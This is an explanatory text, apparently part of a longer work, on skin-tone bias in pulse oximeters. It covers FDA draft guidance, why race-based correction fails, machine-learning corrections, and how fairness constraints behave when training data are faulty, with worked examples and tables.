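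In a JAMA Network commentary, republished by Medical Brief as *Shortcomings of new FDA pulse oximetry guidelines*, Michael Lipnick of the University of California, San Francisco, and colleagues call the FDA draft a significant improvement but warn that it may not work as intended. They object that the limits on offset rest largely on preliminary data from one or two oximeters. The draft also requires only half of the darkest group to meet an objective criterion for dark skin, so a study could qualify with 12.5% of its volunteers meeting it. Manufacturers are still allowed to warm volunteers' hands, which might hide a difference between skin tones. Because few laboratories can run studies of 150 people, Lipnick and colleagues fear that manufacturers will test new models instead of existing ones, and that hospitals will pay for upgrades that are no better. They suggest adjusting the sample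 size during the study according to how the device performs.

The draft also doesn't limit differences in noise between groups. Suppose an oximeter has no offset in any of three equally large groups, but its noise is 2 points in the two lighter groups and 3 points in the darkest. Its ARMS is √((4 + 4 + 9)/3), or about 2.4, and its offsets are equal, so it should pass. Yet it would miss far more cases of low oxygen on dark skin. Noise is also a serious problem in practice. In *Accuracy and Bias of Pulse Oximetry in the Intensive Care Unit*, two of three oximeters failed to meet the 2013 guidance, and the main concern was random error. The estimated effects of skin pigment were small and too uncertain to show a bias or rule one out.

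A hospital choosing oximeters therefore needs the offset and noise for each range of skin tones, which sales material seldom supplies. *Philips Earns FDA 510(k) Clearance for Next-Generation Reusable SpO₂ Clip Sensor* (Pennic, 2026) gives an ARMS of 1.6 points across diverse skin tones. That is a good figure, but it combines offset and noise for all the volunteers. Medtronic says its newly cleared processor is designed for more consistent readings across skin tones, which is a goal rather than a result.

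MedTech Dive reports that the FDA plans to publish a list of oximeters whose labels state that they work equally well across skin tones, and that it has asked makers of existing devices to retest them. Lipnick and colleagues advise buyers to be cautious with lists of newly cleared devices, since laboratory results may not carry over to patients. The Lancet Global Health Commission's report, *Reducing global inequities in medical oxygen access*, calls for action on low-quality oximeters that are inaccurate on darker skin. Large buyers could ask for more than a listing, and the report notes that governments and global health agencies that buy oximeters have their own legal reasons to insist on safe ones.

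### Why correcting by race fails

Subtracting a few points from Black patients' oximeter readings would leave any difference in noise between groups in place, though it would be much cheaper than replacing the oximeters.

Suppose a patient's true saturation is 87%, the alarm sounds when the reading is below 92%, and the oximeter has no offset. The alarm misses this patient if the oximeter reads at least 5 points too high. That error is 2.5 standard deviations if the noise has a standard deviation of 2 points, but only 1.67 if it has a standard deviation of 3 points. To match the lower miss rate, the noisier device's alarm threshold would have to be 94.5% (87 + 2.5 × 3), and many healthy readings fall below that.

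| Noise | Alarm sounds below | Missed at a true 87% | False alarms at a true 96% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 points | 92 | 0.6% | 2% |
| 3 points | 92 | 4.8% | 9% |
| 3 points | 94.5 | 0.6% | 31% |

Moving the alarm threshold has the same effect as subtracting 2.5 points from every reading. It reduces missed cases but adds false alarms, and no threshold lets the noisier device match the other device on both error rates.

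In *Racial Disparities in Pulse Oximetry Cannot Be Fixed With Race-Based Correction*, Patwari, Huang and Bonetta-Misteli found this pattern in 218,000 pairs from American intensive care units. They defined hypoxemia as an arterial saturation below 88% and tested how well a single reading detected it.

| Patients | Alarm sounds below | Hypoxemia detected | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| White | 88.5 | 30% | 2.5% |
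| Black | 88.5 | 22% | 2.8% |
| Black | 90.5 | 29.4% | 4.0% |

Raising the cut-off by 2 points nearly equalised detection but left Black patients with 60% more false alarms. Errors of more than 10 points occurred in 8.1% of Black patients' pairs and 4.9% of White patients'. For Asian patients, a shift of 1 point brought both detection and false alarms close to the rates for White patients, though the data contained about 20 times fewer pairs from Asian patients. A constant correction can work for one group but not another, so it needs to be tested in each.

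These are hospital records, so some of the apparent noise probably comes from the delay of up to ten minutes between the two measurements. The results were similar when the limit was five or twenty minutes, which makes timing a less likely explanation for the racial difference but doesn't rule it out.

Some of the extra noise may come from the racial category itself. Patwari and colleagues point out that Americans classed as Black have a wide range of skin tones. Suppose an oximeter reads 3 points high on half of them and is accurate on the rest, with noise of 2 points for each person. The group then has an average offset of 1.5 points and an apparent noise of √(2² + 1.5²), or 2.5 points. Subtracting 1.5 points from everyone's readings would remove only the offset. A correction based on measured pigment could also remove the noise added by the variation in skin tone, but not the noise that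 comes from a dimmer light signal.

### What a learned correction can add

Machine learning allows a more flexible correction by estimating the arterial value from the reading and other facts about the patient. Karli and Unluturk, in *Addressing Racial Disparities in Pulse Oximetry* (2024), trained several models to do this on Black and White patients in the BOLD data. The inputs were the oximeter reading, race, age, sex, weight, height and the time between the two measurements. They criticise an earlier correction for using blood tests as inputs, because a patient who has just had blood drawn has little need for an oximeter estimate.

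| Correction | Mean squared error | Square root, in points |
|---|---|---|
| None | 30.8 | 5.5 |
| Linear regression | 16.4 | 4.1 |
| Support vector regression | 11.2 | 3.3 |
| Single decision tree | 8.8 | 3.0 |
| Nearest neighbours | 6.5 | 2.5 |
| Random forest | 5.1 | 2.3 |
| XGBoost, after tuning | 4.7 | 2.2 |

Karli and Unluturk also counted patients whose arterial saturation of between 85% and 90% meant they needed treatment, but whose oximeter reading suggested they did not. The uncorrected oximeter missed 219 of 363 Black patients (60%) and 159 of 360 White patients (44%). After correction with XGBoost, it missed none of the Black patients and 49 of the White patients (14%), so the disparity now disadvantaged White patients.

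These results probably overstate how well the models work. Karli and Unluturk balanced the data so that half the cases needed treatment, although such cases are uncommon in practice. If they did this by copying the cases that needed treatment before separating training from test data, some test patients would also have been in the training data. A nearest-neighbour model, which bases its prediction on the most similar patients it has stored, would then do very well just by finding the copy. Its strong result and the absence of misses among Black patients fit this explanation but don't prove it.

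The balancing also makes the uncorrected oximeter look worse, because oximeters tend to read too high at low saturations. A model trained on a sample in which half the patients have low oxygen would tend to estimate too low on a ward where one patient in fifty has it, because its estimates reflect the proportions in the training sample. A hospital that wants to use such a correction should test it on new patients in their natural proportions, with its own oximeters, and report misses and false alarms for each skin tone.

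A manufacturer that builds a correction into the device will probably need a new clearance, because under the FDA draft a significant change to the saturation algorithm is likely to require one. If the hospital applies the correction only inside its warning model, nurses will still see the uncorrected number.

### Repairing labels

When the disparity comes from the label, the hospital can choose a target closer to what it cares about, as when researchers retrained the care-management algorithm on illness instead of cost. This is the easiest repair if the records already contain a better target. If they don't, someone has to collect it, and a small sample of reviewed charts can help a lot.

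In the earlier example, doctors transferred 20% of patients at a given score in both groups, but this was only 80% of the deteriorating patients in group $a$ and 50% in group $b$. If chart reviewers can estimate those shares, the hospital can divide by them:

$$\frac{20\%}{0.8}=25\% \qquad\text{and}\qquad \frac{20\%}{0.5}=40\%.$$

The corrected risks are right if doctors transfer hardly anyone who isn't deteriorating, and if the share of deteriorating patients they miss is the same at every score. If doctors mostly miss patients with reassuring readings, the correction will be too small for those patients and too large for others. In that case, the developer needs enough reviewed charts to train a new model.

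The correction is also only as precise as the review. With 100 true cases from group $b$, the estimate of 50% has a margin of error of about 10 points, so the true risk could be from 33% to 50%. That range is wide, but all of it is above group $a$'s 25%. The hospital could start using the corrected risks and refine them as reviewers read more charts.

The model's developer can't make this repair alone, because only clinicians can say which past patients should have gone to intensive care and only the hospital's managers can decide what the alarm is for. Better recall on a fresh set of reviewed charts is the evidence that the repair works, even if recall measured against actual transfers falls.

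### Repairing training

If training is at fault, the developer can usually reduce the disparity without new instruments or labels. Training on more patients from a group helps as long as the added data still lowers the model's error for that group. Retraining on diverse photographs closed the skin-tone gap in two dermatology algorithms, although better labels may have contributed. A group-aware model helps when the same inputs mean different things in different groups and the labels are sound, but if the labels are biased, it can learn the bias more accurately.

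A different objective can help when the model has to compromise between groups. In the earlier example, one version of the model made 90 errors in group $a$ and 40 in group $b$, and the other made 126 and 20. If each error in group $b$ counts $w$ times, training compares

$$90+40w \quad\text{with}\quad 126+20w$$

and prefers the second version once $w$ exceeds 1.8. That version spares 20 people in group $b$ an error and causes 36 more in group $a$. Whether this is a good exchange depends on how much harm each error does. A more flexible model might avoid the exchange altogether, so the developer should try that first.

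### Forcing equal results on faulty data

A developer who doesn't know the cause of a disparity can still make the groups' rates match by adding a fairness constraint to training. Common constraints require the same alarm rate in each group (demographic parity), equal recall, or equal false-alarm rates. Equalised odds requires the last two together. But the developer calculates these rates from the recorded data, so if the data are wrong, the constraint may equalise the wrong thing.

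In *Social Bias Meets Data Bias* (2023), Liao and Naghizadeh worked out which fairness constraints still hold under which data errors. In their setting, a decision-maker accepts everyone above a score threshold, which may differ by group. People with higher scores are more likely to qualify. The decision-maker chooses the thresholds that maximise its utility on faulty data, subject to one fairness constraint, and then applies them to correct data. The table restates the results for a warning model, where "qualifying" means needing an alarm.

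| Error in the training data | Equal share of alarms | Equal recall | Equal false-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| True cases in the disadvantaged group recorded as healthy | holds | holds | fails |
| Healthy people in the advantaged group recorded as true cases | holds | generally fails | holds |
| Scores too low for true cases in the disadvantaged group | generally fails | generally fails | holds |
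| Scores too low for healthy people in the disadvantaged group | generally fails | holds | generally fails |
| Scores too low for everyone in the disadvantaged group | generally fails | generally fails | generally fails |

The results for labels hold only if the errors are random and occur at the same rate for every score. Suppose 100 of 1,000 patients in group $b$ deteriorate, and the model flags 60% of them and 10% of the other 900. It does equally well in group $a$, so there is no disparity. Now suppose the records miss a random half of group $b$'s cases. Recall against the records is 30 of 50, still 60%. But the model's 120 other alarms all count as false, including 30 that were right, so the recorded false-alarm rate is 120 of 950, or 12.6%.

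A developer who insists on equal false-alarm rates will raise the threshold for group $b$ until the recorded rate is 10%. If scores follow bell curves of equal width, this lowers true recall in that group from 60% to about 54%, creating a 6-point gap between the groups where there was none. If the lost cases had been those with unusual symptoms instead of a random half, equal recall would have failed too.

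Basu, Hammarlund and colleagues, in *Understanding Algorithmic Discrimination in Health Economics Through the Lens of Measurement Errors*, show that imposing equalised odds as a constraint may increase discrimination when the outcome contains measurement error. In their framework, algorithmic discrimination requires both measurement error in the outcome or the predictors and selection into the data that is related to the outcome, as when the records cover only people who sought care.

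Hospitals could easily create the situation in the bottom three rows of the table. An oximeter that reads high makes the score too low for the affected patients. If a hospital sets its alarm thresholds with that oximeter and keeps them after buying a better one, it is applying thresholds based on faulty data to correct data. If the hospital keeps using the same faulty oximeter and the labels are right, equal recall in the training data should carry over to the ward.

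Liao and Naghizadeh also tested the theory on American credit scores, using lending decisions instead of alarms. They treated the recorded repayment rates as correct and then lowered them for Black borrowers by up to half. The constraint on false positives kept the gap below 1 percentage point on the correct data, but the gap grew to about 4 points after the rates were lowered. Equal selection and equal recall still held. The one exception to the theory was on a smaller German credit dataset, where equal recall held despite an error that should have broken it, partly because the error affected few people.

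A constraint can meet its criterion and still lead to worse decisions. In the theory, under an equal recall constraint, underrecording one group's true cases raises the thresholds for both groups, so a hospital would issue too few alarms for everyone. But a lender with no constraint would have excluded Black borrowers entirely even at low rates of label error, and every constraint prevented that. Constrained models were also sometimes more accurate than unconstrained ones when the training labels were biased. So a developer with good reason to suspect randomly missed cases can defend equal recall as a temporary measure. Any constraint is much harder to defend when nobody has looked for the error. Baumann (2025), in *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning*, adds that some constraints meant to help leave particular subgroups significantly worse off, so the developer should check results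 within groups as well as between them.

### Acting before the cause is settled

Hospitals often have to act while the diagnosis is uncertain or the repair is years away. If a hospital has to keep its oximeters, staff can treat each reading as a range. According to the sample label in the FDA draft, a reading of 90% may mean an arterial saturation of 87% to 93%, and a trend, such as a fall from 97% to 90%, may be more informative than one number. Lipnick and colleagues recommend teaching clinicians not to withhold care because of an absolute cut-off.

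Blood tests can check borderline readings. With noise of 3 points, suppose the alarm stays at 92 and staff take an arterial sample from anyone who reads between 92 and 94.5. Among patients with a true saturation of 87%, the hospital again misses only 0.6%. Among those at 96%, 9% get a false alarm and 22% get a blood test they don't need, whereas moving the alarm to 94.5 would give all 31% a false alarm. The rule is the same for every patient, so staff don't have to classify anyone by race. Arterial sampling is costly and painful, though, and on a large ward the hospital would probably limit it to patients with other warning signs.

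Some quantities, such as pain or the need for care, have no reference measurement. The hospital can then ask how large the error would have to be to change its decision. Liao and Naghizadeh mention a framework of this kind by Fogliato, Chouldechova and G'Sell for judging a model's fairness when its labels are biased. In the transfer example, suppose experts agree that doctors catch 80% of true cases in group $a$ and between 40% and 70% in group $b$. The corrected risk is then 25% in group $a$ and between 29% and 50% in group $b$. More alarms for group $b$ are justified throughout that range, although the right number remains uncertain. If the experts' range for group $b$ had extended to 90%, the conclusion could have reversed.

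How much testing to do before a repair depends partly on how much a wrong repair would cost. Suppose new oximeters cost \$200,000 and the hospital puts the chance that the old ones caused the disparity at 60%. Buying at once carries a 40% chance of leaving the disparity in place, an expected waste of \$80,000 if the new devices bring no other benefit. A \$10,000 study with arterial samples is well worth doing if it can settle the question quickly. If the oximeters are to blame, patients will keep getting inaccurate readings during the study, so the hospital could begin the extra blood tests while it runs.

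Temporary measures also need a planned end. Anyone who raises an alarm threshold to compensate for a faulty oximeter should record which device the change was for, so that the hospital can lower the threshold when it gets a better oximeter.
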